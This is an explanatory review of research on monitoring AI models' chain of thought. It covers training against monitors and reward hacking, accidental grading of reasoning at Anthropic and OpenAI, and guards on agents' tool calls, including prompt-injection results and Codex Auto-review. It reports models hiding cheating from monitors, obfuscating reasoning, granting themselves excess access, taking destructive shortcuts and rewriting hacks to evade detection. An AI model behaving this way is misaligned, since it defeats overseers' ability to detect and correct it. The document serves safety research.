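| BigMath | Task | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| BigMath | Task and monitor | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
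| BigMath | Task, monitor and mutual information | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
| Lean4 | Task | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Lean4 | Task and monitor | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Lean4 | Task, monitor and mutual information | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| MBPP | Task | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| MBPP | Task and monitor | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| MBPP | Task, monitor and mutual information | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |

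In BigMath and Lean4, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even with the task reward alone, and fell further when the monitor was added to the reward. In a repeat of the Lean4 test with a different model, Gemma, accuracy dropped from 73.5% at the start of training to 17.1% at the end with the task reward, and from 68.0% to 1.9% with the monitor reward added. MBPP was more like OpenAI's experiment, because the monitor stayed accurate until its verdict was added to the reward.

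One possible explanation is that the BigMath exploit requires no working out, so the answer no longer depends on the reasoning. Because the task reward depends only on the answer, it can't favour one chain of thought over another that leads to the same answer.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found the same problem with three larger models. The rewards favoured something other than what the prompt asked for, such as exceeding a word limit, and again no monitor affected the reward. By the end of training, the models exploited the reward in 59% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model and task. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the exploits. A stronger monitor helped only where the reasoning contained relevant evidence.

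Ordinary training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained models on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following. They rewarded correct answers and planted no flaw. Monitorability often rose in the first 300 steps and then levelled off or declined. The gains depended heavily on the training data and were largest when it included instruction-following tasks.

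Grading the final output can affect the reasoning too. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may also begin to write safe-looking reasoning. A developer who trains with an output classifier may therefore make a reasoning monitor less effective, even without grading the reasoning.

### A reward for informative reasoning

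The third reward in the table uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it measures how much the reasoning helps predict the answer, beyond what the prompt reveals. Calculating it requires no examples of good or bad behaviour.

For each prompt *x*, the training program samples 16 chains of thought, each followed by an answer. It then compares how probable an answer *o* is after its own reasoning *z* with how probable it is, on average, after all 16 chains:

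score = log *π*(*o* | *x*, *z*) − log [(1/16) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *π*(*o* | *x*, *z*<sub>*k*</sub>)]

Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of the other 15 chains. The average over all 16 is about 0.24, so the score is log(0.8/0.24), or about 1.2. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after all 16 chains, the score is 0. The program divides the score by the length of the answer and caps the resulting reward.

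Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I*) over reading only the prompt, where *I* is the information that the reasoning carries about the misbehaviour in question. The reward uses information about the whole answer, which can be greater than *I* but never less. A model can therefore earn this reward with reasoning that predicts parts of the answer unrelated to misbehaviour.

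With all three rewards, the monitor was 94.3% accurate in BigMath, 88.9% in MBPP and 51.2% in Lean4. Accuracy depends on how much cheating there is to find, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would still be right about every answer that wasn't an exploit. Such a monitor would score 98.7% in BigMath, 88.1% in MBPP and 74.2% in Lean4, which is close to the real monitor's accuracy in MBPP and higher in the other two. The improvement in the table therefore comes mostly from less cheating, which is valuable but doesn't show that the monitor would catch the cheating that remained.

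Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) later measured this directly in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They took a coding model that had learned to evade a monitor and trained it further with a version of the mutual-information reward. They left out the task reward and the monitor's verdicts, and limited how much the model's answers after a given chain of thought could change.

Cheating fell from 86.3% to 26.6% of answers, and the monitor's recall on cheating answers rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. Undetected cheating therefore fell from about 85% of answers to about 17%. False alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9% of the answers that weren't cheating. Rewarding the model for longer reasoning raised recall to only 3.9%. In a simulated customer-support task, where a different model had learned to deny product defects, recall on deceptive replies rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

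These results show that developers can train for monitorability and partly repair earlier damage. But the repair didn't use the monitor, so the results don't show that grading with a monitor is safe.

Another weakness is that the score depends on how well the model itself can use its reasoning to predict the answer, so text that is informative to the model but unreadable to a monitor can still score well. The earlier study tested this by rewarding a small model for both solving equations and making the monitor expect a wrong answer. With the mutual-information reward added, one of five runs produced fully readable reasoning, and three still partly evaded the monitor. The fifth had the highest mutual-information score, even though the monitor couldn't follow its reasoning and the model failed at the equations.

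### When the two parts of a reward conflict

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to predict such damage before training starts. They split the reward into an output part, which depends only on the final answer or action, and a reasoning part, which depends only on the text of the chain of thought. The prediction depends on how the two fit together:

- **In conflict:** reasoning that earns a high score can't accurately describe the work needed for a high output reward. Monitorability should fall.
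- **Orthogonal:** the model can earn both rewards while describing its work accurately. An example is a reward for writing in capital letters, which should do no harm.
- **Aligned:** reasoning that earns a high score also leads to better outputs, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a proof. Monitorability should stay the same or improve.

The framework assumes that the reasoning is transparent at first and that the model needs it for the task. The researchers tested their predictions on two tasks, inserting a backdoor into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability collapsed under the rewards they classed as conflicting and stayed high under the others. Models also found the conflicting rewards harder to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments found no damage to monitorability.

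OpenAI's second experiment is a clear case of conflict, because the tests rewarded cheating and the monitor penalised an honest account of it. If the tests had been sound, cheating would have earned nothing and the same penalty need not have caused a conflict. A developer therefore has to know about a flaw in the output reward to classify the combination correctly. This limits the framework when nobody knows about the flaw, which is when monitors are most useful. The framework also doesn't explain the decline in BigMath under the task reward alone, where the reward had no reasoning part to cause a conflict.

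An example with invented numbers shows how the incentives change. Passing the tests earns 1 point, but an answer that sets off the monitor earns nothing. Honest work passes half the time and never sets off the monitor. An exploit always passes if the model reasons about it openly, but the monitor catches it 95% of the time. Without open reasoning, the exploit passes only 80% of the time, and the monitor never catches it. The last column adds 0.4 points for informative reasoning.

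| Strategy | Task reward | Task and monitor | Task, monitor and informative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Exploit with open reasoning | 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Exploit without open reasoning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With only the task reward, the learner cheats openly. Once the monitor is added, honest work is the best option the learner knows, until it discovers that it can use the same exploit without reasoning about it openly. This would produce the pattern in OpenAI's experiment, an early improvement followed by cheating that was no longer visible in the chain of thought.

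The extra reward makes honest work earn the most of the three, but only by a small margin. If honest work passed 30% of the time instead of 50%, it would earn 0.7 points and the hidden exploit would again earn the most. Anwar and colleagues explain their own mixed results similarly. In MBPP, the model could satisfy every reward by solving the problem and explaining how. In the equation task, the rewards conflicted, and the mutual-information reward was much less effective.

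### A monitor that training has never used

The same monitor provides much stronger evidence about a model if its score has never affected that model's training. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that cheats. A monitor passes 5% of the cheating models and 95% of the honest ones. If nobody used the monitor in training, a model that passes has only a 5% chance of being a cheat:

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05

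Now suppose the developer trains every model to satisfy the monitor, until 99% of both the cheating and the honest models pass. A model that passes then has the same 50% chance of cheating as an untested model. In practice, the training may also have made some models honest, but the developer can no longer use the monitor to tell how many.

Using a monitor to reject models is different from using it to train them. If a developer discards every model that fails and starts again from a new random seed, the 5% figure applies to the first model that passes, however many attempts it takes. The figure no longer applies if the developer adjusts training in response to alarms and keeps whichever adjustments stop the alarms. Baker and colleagues raise a similar concern that repairing the flaws their monitor found might steer training towards exploits it misses, although they had no evidence that this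 happened.

A low alarm rate that the reward has enforced reveals as little about the model as a steady temperature reveals about a furnace whose controller is running. (The comparison is again an inference.)

### Whether to grade reasoning at all

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on its reasoning or on any technique they use to analyse that reasoning, because they would lose their way of discovering misbehaviour. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability".

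OpenAI's experiment supports this position because the early gains make grading look safe, and without an independent measure of cheating, nobody can tell when to stop. A developer who grades reasoning therefore risks losing a valuable check for a modest improvement. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* adds a reason to expect ungraded reasoning to be candid: training never punishes the model for what it writes there.

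But leaving the reasoning ungraded isn't enough to keep it informative, as BigMath and Lean4 show. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning anyway.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for more grading of the chain of thought. All alignment training already rewards an imperfect substitute for good behaviour, such as a human's or another model's opinion of an answer, and the results have been useful even though those graders can also be fooled. The paper cites the researcher Neel Nanda's argument that there is no fundamental reason to allow pressure on outputs but forbid it on a model's internal workings. Experiments are needed to find out which kinds of pressure are safe. If the task reward can damage monitorability by itself, adding a suitable objective may be safer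 than leaving the reasoning alone.

A monitor's score can also reward disclosure instead of penalising suspicious text. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds something to the prompt that may influence the answer, and rewards the model for admitting the influence. The model earns 4 points if the answer follows the influence and the reasoning says so, loses 2 if only one of these is true, and earns 0 if neither is. This removes the incentive to hide an influence, but following and admitting one also earns more points than ignoring it, so developers would need to check that the model hadn't become easier to sway.

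*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests using some monitors for training and keeping others for evaluation. This works only if the two groups miss different things. On BigMath, a separate, stronger model also rated how completely the reasoning accounted for the answer. Its rating rose from 2.1 to 3.3 out of 4 when the monitor was added to the reward, while the monitor's accuracy fell to 6.4%. A high rating from a second model is therefore not enough to show that the first monitor still works.

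An experiment could separate the two positions by training one group of models with the task and mutual-information rewards, and another with the same rewards plus a monitor's score. The researchers would need an independent measure of cheating and a second monitor held out until training ended. They would then compare what share of each group's remaining cheating the second monitor caught (its recall), since accuracy can rise just because the models cheat less.

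If recall were equally high in both groups and the graded models cheated less, grading would have helped without depriving the developer of an independent check. If the training monitor stopped flagging cheating while the second monitor's recall fell, the case for never grading would be much stronger. The test would be most informative with capable models, long training runs and exploits that the researchers hadn't planted. Released models whose reasoning developers accidentally graded provide some evidence at that scale, but they lack matched groups for comparison.

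## OpenAI and Anthropic models whose reasoning was graded by accident

OpenAI and Anthropic both intend to keep a model's reasoning from affecting its reward. When a model finishes a training episode (one attempt at a task), monitors may read everything it wrote, including the chain of thought. The grader, often another language model, should receive only the answer and the actions. The code for every training task has to maintain this separation, and in 2026 both companies disclosed that in some tasks the grader had also received the reasoning.

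### Monitors held out like a test set

Machine-learning developers usually hold back some data, called a test set, to check a finished model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes treating the company's monitors the same way. If a monitor finds a problem, staff build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it, test fixes against that evaluation, and take the training data for the fix from a third source. They don't keep adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging problems.

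In early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself more access than it should have or took destructive shortcuts. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and gave no reward for completing them. The model therefore had nothing to gain from misbehaving more discreetly, unlike the agent in OpenAI's coding experiment.

Anthropic also tested a key component of its training monitor on realistic reward hacks, which are ways to earn reward without doing the task as intended. The component detected about 90% of these hacks often enough to rate them as severe issues. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught. With one attempt per transcript, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but no hack dropped below the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between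 rounds, about 40% of the hacks dropped below the threshold. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically harsh because Anthropic doesn't train against the monitor, but that argument holds only while no feedback from the monitor reaches the model.

### Three incidents at Anthropic

Keeping a monitor's verdict out of the reward isn't enough if some other grader can read the reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases of this at Anthropic. (Redwood is an AI safety research organisation, and CoT is short for chain of thought.)

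The earliest case involved Claude Opus 4 and, according to Redwood, was disclosed in a pilot risk report by Anthropic (2025). It seems to have resulted more from a misunderstanding than a bug, because the company hadn't decided whether avoiding this kind of training was a priority. Later, a technical error exposed the reasoning to grading in fewer than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training.

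The third case was much larger. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that reward code had been able to read the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were office work, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview.

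Redwood Research guesses that many groups were writing training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that noticing the problem in the earlier models should have taken a few hours. Reading the exact input to the grader in 100 random episodes would probably have been enough, if the reader knew that the input wasn't supposed to include reasoning.

Whether 100 is enough depends on the size of the leak. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes new estimates that Anthropic published in August 2026. The last column below is calculated from those estimates, assuming a random sample and a reader who never misses exposed reasoning.

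| Model | Training episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance of finding at least one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

So this audit would almost certainly have caught the leak in Mythos Preview, but would probably have missed the ones in Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8%, possibly because the August estimates count only episodes that Anthropic trained on.

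The estimates may still be too low. Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the leaks were fixed, then found more. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the 2.7% figure is a lower bound and that new controls aim for less than 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, someone would have to read about 3,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of finding an affected one.

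Redwood Research also suggests a test that a computer can run at scale. A program takes a random episode, changes the reasoning, leaves everything else alone and runs the grader again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the grader is using the reasoning. In control engineers' terms, the changed reasoning is excitation. (The comparison is an inference.)

### What happened to Mythos Preview's reasoning

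In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model. In one reassuring test, replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance on mathematics problems, so it wasn't relying on a private code hidden in the wording.

SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without giving it away. The success rate on transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8%. Anthropic considered this a modest but notable improvement in the model's ability to control what its reasoning contains.

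By August, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, Anthropic believed the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful. Mowshowitz expects the damage to reduce trust in future models' reasoning too.

However, the SHADE-Arena result is weak evidence about the cause. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, and accidental grading wasn't the only difference in how Anthropic trained them. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both make a model better at controlling its chain of thought. Monitorability can therefore decline from one model to the next even if no grader reads the reasoning. Some of Opus 4.6's reasoning was also exposed to graders, so it isn't a clean baseline.

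### OpenAI's scan of its earlier training runs

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake as Anthropic. Redwood's article about Anthropic had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding it. OpenAI had built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought, and a scan of past runs found that some graders, language models that read transcripts and score them for the reward, had access to the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of what followed.

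The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI put the share of affected samples at under 3.8% in the worst case. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes.

OpenAI looked for damage in several ways:

- It compared the grader's scores with and without access to the reasoning. The two versions agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access but had slightly different prompts.
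- It tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant.
- It reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score. It didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- It ran separate experiments on how much grading it takes to change particular properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounds. All but one of these used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the properties they tested didn't change substantially.

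OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. The rerun is the most valuable of these checks because it is the closest to a controlled experiment. But judging by its name, Instant may reason less than Thinking, which would make it less informative for this purpose.

### What Redwood accepted and what it couldn't rule out

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. The comparisons make a large effect unlikely, and the reviewer found the separate experiments compelling for the properties they covered.

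The remaining concern is that these tests could miss small or rare effects. Suppose two graders without access to the reasoning disagree on 3% of episodes because their prompts differ. If access to the reasoning changed the score in a further 1% of episodes, the comparison could easily miss it.

A rare effect could be more worrying. In one of Redwood's hypothetical scenarios, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the graded episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. That would be about 15 episodes per million across the whole run. (The review gives a figure ten times as large, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The average score would hardly change, but the model would be penalized in the episodes where it had revealed something important.

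Even such a small share could matter. In a hypothetical run of 100 million episodes, the grader would penalise about 1,500 mentions of these goals, and nothing in the other episodes would reward the model for continuing to mention them. The model might then stop mentioning them, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

Ordinary spot checks could also miss this. If a model mentions such goals in 0.1% of episodes, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no mention 37% of the time. Finding no mentions in a sample from the trained model would therefore be weak evidence about whether training had suppressed them.

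The reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of misaligned goals or something similarly concerning. Even if it had, a plan to do damage would probably still appear in the chain of thought if the model needed to reason about it. Developers would mainly lose evidence of what the model is inclined to do, which they want before they deploy it or train another model on its outputs.

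OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the 0.1% scenario was unlikely but couldn't share why. They did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. The reviewer considers the conclusion very reasonable for readers who trust OpenAI to have resolved the remaining uncertainties favourably, but "absolutely not convincing" for those who suspect the company of selecting its evidence.

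### The dose of grading

The percentages don't show how hard training pushed on the reasoning. That also depends on the number of episodes and on how much the reasoning changed each score. Suppose the reward is

*r* = *r*<sub>task</sub> + *δc*

where *c* is the grader's opinion of the reasoning, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and *δ* is the weight of that opinion. Putting this into the policy-gradient update gives an average of

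∇log *π* · *r*<sub>task</sub> + *δ* · ∇log *π* · *c*

The second term is the push from grading the reasoning. Over *N* graded episodes, its total is roughly proportional to *Nδ*, as long as the policy doesn't change much.

Redwood Research uses the same scaling rule. If the reasoning's effect on the reward is one ten-thousandth as large as the reward's total variation, training on 10,000 episodes changes the reasoning about as much as training on one episode scored entirely on its reasoning. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this rule but says frontier developers probably know much more about it.

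A tiny *δ* can therefore still matter if *N* is very large. Redwood guesses that the GPT-5.4 Thinking run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of them and the reasoning changed its verdict in 1% of those cases, the changed verdicts would cover 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published research on how quickly grading damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the actual amount but treats it as commercially sensitive.

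### What the graders could reward

Access to the reasoning doesn't always affect the reward. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will give the same score whatever the model wrote beforehand. A preference model, which scores responses according to what people tend to prefer, might mark down reasoning that sounds doubtful or admits to taking a shortcut. Those admissions are exactly what a monitor needs. (These examples are hypothetical.)

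Anthropic says the exposed reasoning reached preference models in some cases. Its 8% figure therefore counts an episode where the reward code ignored the reasoning the same as one where a preference model punished an admission. OpenAI's comparison of the grader with and without access to the reasoning is more useful here because it measures whether the reasoning changed the score. Redwood suggested also dividing the average difference between the two versions' scores by the standard deviation of the reward, which would directly estimate *δ* relative to the reward's total variation.

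### Other routes into the reasoning

Even a perfect rerun of training that didn't expose the reasoning might not produce an unaffected model. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones, so both the original model and the rerun could inherit habits from an earlier model whose reasoning had been graded. Anthropic acknowledges that it trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. It also selected some of the transcripts using filters that could read the chain of thought.

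Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that accidental grading isn't the main pressure on the reasoning of Anthropic's models. He guesses that the models don't distinguish strongly between their reasoning and their answers, and sometimes reason in their answers, so training on the answers would shape the reasoning too. He also expects pressure on the reasoning to mostly change what a model writes down, and not to make it much better at solving hard problems without written reasoning.

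This is partly why Redwood Research's reviewer warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. A developer could prevent all of it and still lose the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, through inherited habits or the grading of outputs.

Losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning would be more serious for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough. Anthropic doesn't consider reading a model's reasoning a reliable general way to detect attempted harm, and Redwood notes that Anthropic's risk assessment doesn't depend much on it.

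### Monitors that can stop a training run

A monitor can intervene in training without its score entering the reward. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage from training to public release, starting with sandboxes for models still in development. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

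Control Room, the system that carries out such stops, covers the episodes that models generate for training as well as evaluations and data processing. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other parts of the company's infrastructure fail. If Control Room itself fails, the models' output is cut off, so they can't continue unsupervised.

An alarm for internet access responds to what the model did, so rewording the reasoning wouldn't prevent it. Stopping the job also gives the learning algorithm no score. But the training code still has to do something with the interrupted episode. If it records the episode as a failed attempt worth 0 points, the monitor has become a grader by accident. If it drops the episode and carries on, it biases the update, as discarding blocked tool calls does. Both effects should be small if stops are rare. (These are inferences from how the updates work, not effects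 that OpenAI has reported.)

Engineers can avoid both problems by returning to a copy of the model saved before the incident and fixing the cause. Anthropic did this after a different mistake, according to the risk report that Mowshowitz quotes. A dataset meant only to teach an early version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to report misbehaviour was teaching it to misbehave. Correcting the data largely fixed the problem, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before it introduced the dataset.

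The same remedy would work for exposed reasoning if a detector found it early enough. OpenAI's scan of past runs came too late because the models had already learned from the affected scores. A detector that checks graders during training could stop the run before much of the reward depended on the reasoning.

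## Coding and tool-using agents given a guard after training

A tool guard intervenes on a smaller scale than a system that halts a training run. It blocks one command and usually lets the agent continue. Because the agent can read the refusal, it has some chance of adapting to a guard it never trained with.

### A new guard in customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested this with their guard LeanGuard, which checks each tool call against formal rules. A typical rule required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing an order. They used five ready-made Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, which had not been trained with the guard. Each model attempted 278 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company.

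The models attempted every task under three conditions: without a guard, with a guard that reported only that a denied call had not gone through, and with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model size (parameters) | No guard | Bare denial | Explained denial | Explained denial compared with no guard |
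|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% | −3.6 points |
| 2 billion | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% | +4.4 points |
| 4 billion | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% | −1.4 points |
| 9 billion | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% | −1.8 points |
| 27 billion | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% | −6.5 points |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% | −1.8 points |

The guard lowered overall success by 3.8 points with bare denials and by 1.8 points with explained denials. Only the first drop is statistically significant. But the difference between the two guarded conditions isn't significant, so the test doesn't establish that explanations raise success.

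The differences between models are even less certain, because each model tried each task only once per condition. The largest model seems to do badly with explanations, since it failed 43 tasks with explained denials that it solved with bare ones. But the explanations can't have caused 35 of those failures, because the model never received a denial in those attempts.

Explanations had a clearer effect on what the agents did next. The number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, mainly because agents repeated refused calls less often. The 2-billion-parameter model made 1.9 attempts at each denied action when denials came without explanations, and 1.4 when they came with them. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%.

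That is still low, although the agents were right to drop some of the denied actions, which were forbidden outright. Others needed only a small correction. Sankar and colleagues later ran LeanGuard's search for permitted alternatives on 252 calls that the guard had refused because of a wrong value. It found one for 88 of them, most often a refund to the original payment method. The agents had made the corrected call themselves in 22 of those 88 cases, and 16 of those 22 tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. Training with the guard might give agents practice at finding such corrections, though nobody tested this.

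Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the companies' records, and with it they made none.

A guard's rules can reduce an agent's success on harmless tasks far more than the agent's inexperience with the guard does. In another test, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read data but not change it. This cut the success of direct prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the agent malicious instructions, from 57.9% to 5.9%. But success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changing data. In the phone-company tasks, which rarely did, success was practically unchanged. Training an agent with the guard can't prevent this loss, because the guard forbids the changes that the tasks require.

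### How much the guard's feedback adds

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared three guards in *RAIL Guard*, using a tool made by their own company. One guard read only the agent's text and blocked the tool call if the text looked unsafe. Another checked the call itself. The third also checked the call, but reported any problems to the agent so that it could revise its plan. They tested four models on 400 scenarios each, and the table gives the percentage of scenarios that ended in an unsafe tool call.

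| Guard | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Checks text | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| Checks calls | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| Checks calls and allows revision | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

The guards did not measurably reduce task completion, which stayed between 70.2% and 71.3%. The two that checked tool calls did significantly better than no guard, but any benefit from the chance to revise a plan was too small for the test to detect. The best guard depended on the model. Checking text worked unusually well for Claude, which tended not to make a tool call after refusing in words.

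Feedback matters more when only part of a task is harmful. Suppose an agent is summarising web pages, and one of them contains an instruction to send the user's files elsewhere. The agent should ignore the instruction and finish the summary, but a guard that can only allow or block may stop the summary along with the file transfer.

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, therefore trained a guard that gives the agent feedback instead of ending the task. They reported that it reduced harmful calls by 65% on average and improved completion of harmless tasks under prompt injection by about 10%. But when Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ToolSafe with Kimi-2.5 in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, completion of harmless tasks fell from 57.7% to 10.1%. The two teams used different agents and tasks, and Sun and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method.

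In this method, the guard can let an action proceed, refuse the whole request, or tell the agent what to change. In one comparison, only the guard changed, while the agent and the feedback loop stayed the same. The attacks were instructions planted in tool results.

| Agent | Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | From ToolSafe | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | With three verdicts | 6.1% | 61.6% |
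| GPT-5.1 | From ToolSafe | 3.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | With three verdicts | 11.4% | 72.8% |

The more specific feedback preserved much more legitimate work but let more attacks through, especially with GPT-5.1. The agents had no extra training, so the content of a denial can matter a great deal even when the guard is added after training.

Sometimes a guard's interruption may matter more than the content of its feedback. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied guards that predict the consequences of an action and send risky ones back for revision. In digital office work, such a guard raised the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, three of the four models completed fewer tasks with confirmed safety with the guard than without it.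 When the researchers corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, so the agents can't have been relying only on the content of the predictions.

Putting the rules in the agent's instructions is a cheaper alternative to a guard. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared this with adding a trained guard, which reduced successful attacks by a further 40% to 44% and rejected fewer harmless requests.

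### Restrictions that look like ordinary errors

Some restrictions produce no denial message. If a company limits what any program on a machine can do, a coding agent just finds that a download fails or a folder is read-only. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, both without restrictions and under typical company restrictions that the agents were not told about. The strictest version limited internet access, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

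On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents still rarely gave up early (2.7% of runs, up from 2.4%), but many more runs ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. Most of the drop came from the 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked, where success fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The success rate on the other 50 hardly changed.

The restrictions raised the average cost across all 89 tasks by between 16% and 167%, depending on the agent. Grok 4.5 had the largest increase in cost and the smallest drop in success. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs by another agent and attributed almost all of its extra cost to workarounds, such as building a tool from source code because it couldn't download a finished version.

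### A denial in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI released a guard called Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox and needs the user's approval for anything beyond it, such as a network request or an edit to a file elsewhere on the computer. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent decides whether to approve these actions.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the results with 10,000 actions from internal use:

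- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7.
- After 4 of the denials, Codex continued by a safer path. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

Users therefore had to answer 3 requests instead of 720. The proportions vary with the work and the settings, but OpenAI estimates that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

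In constructed tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions (risky steps that went beyond what the user had asked for) and missed the rest. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it, and the company doesn't present it as a guarantee of security.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when the reviewer denies an action, the main agent receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect means. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative"; otherwise it must stop and ask. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

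Codex ends the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. The reviewer denies about 1% of requests, so if denials were independent, the chance that any three consecutive reviews would all be denials is about one in a million. The rule should therefore mostly stop agents that keep trying to get past the same restriction.

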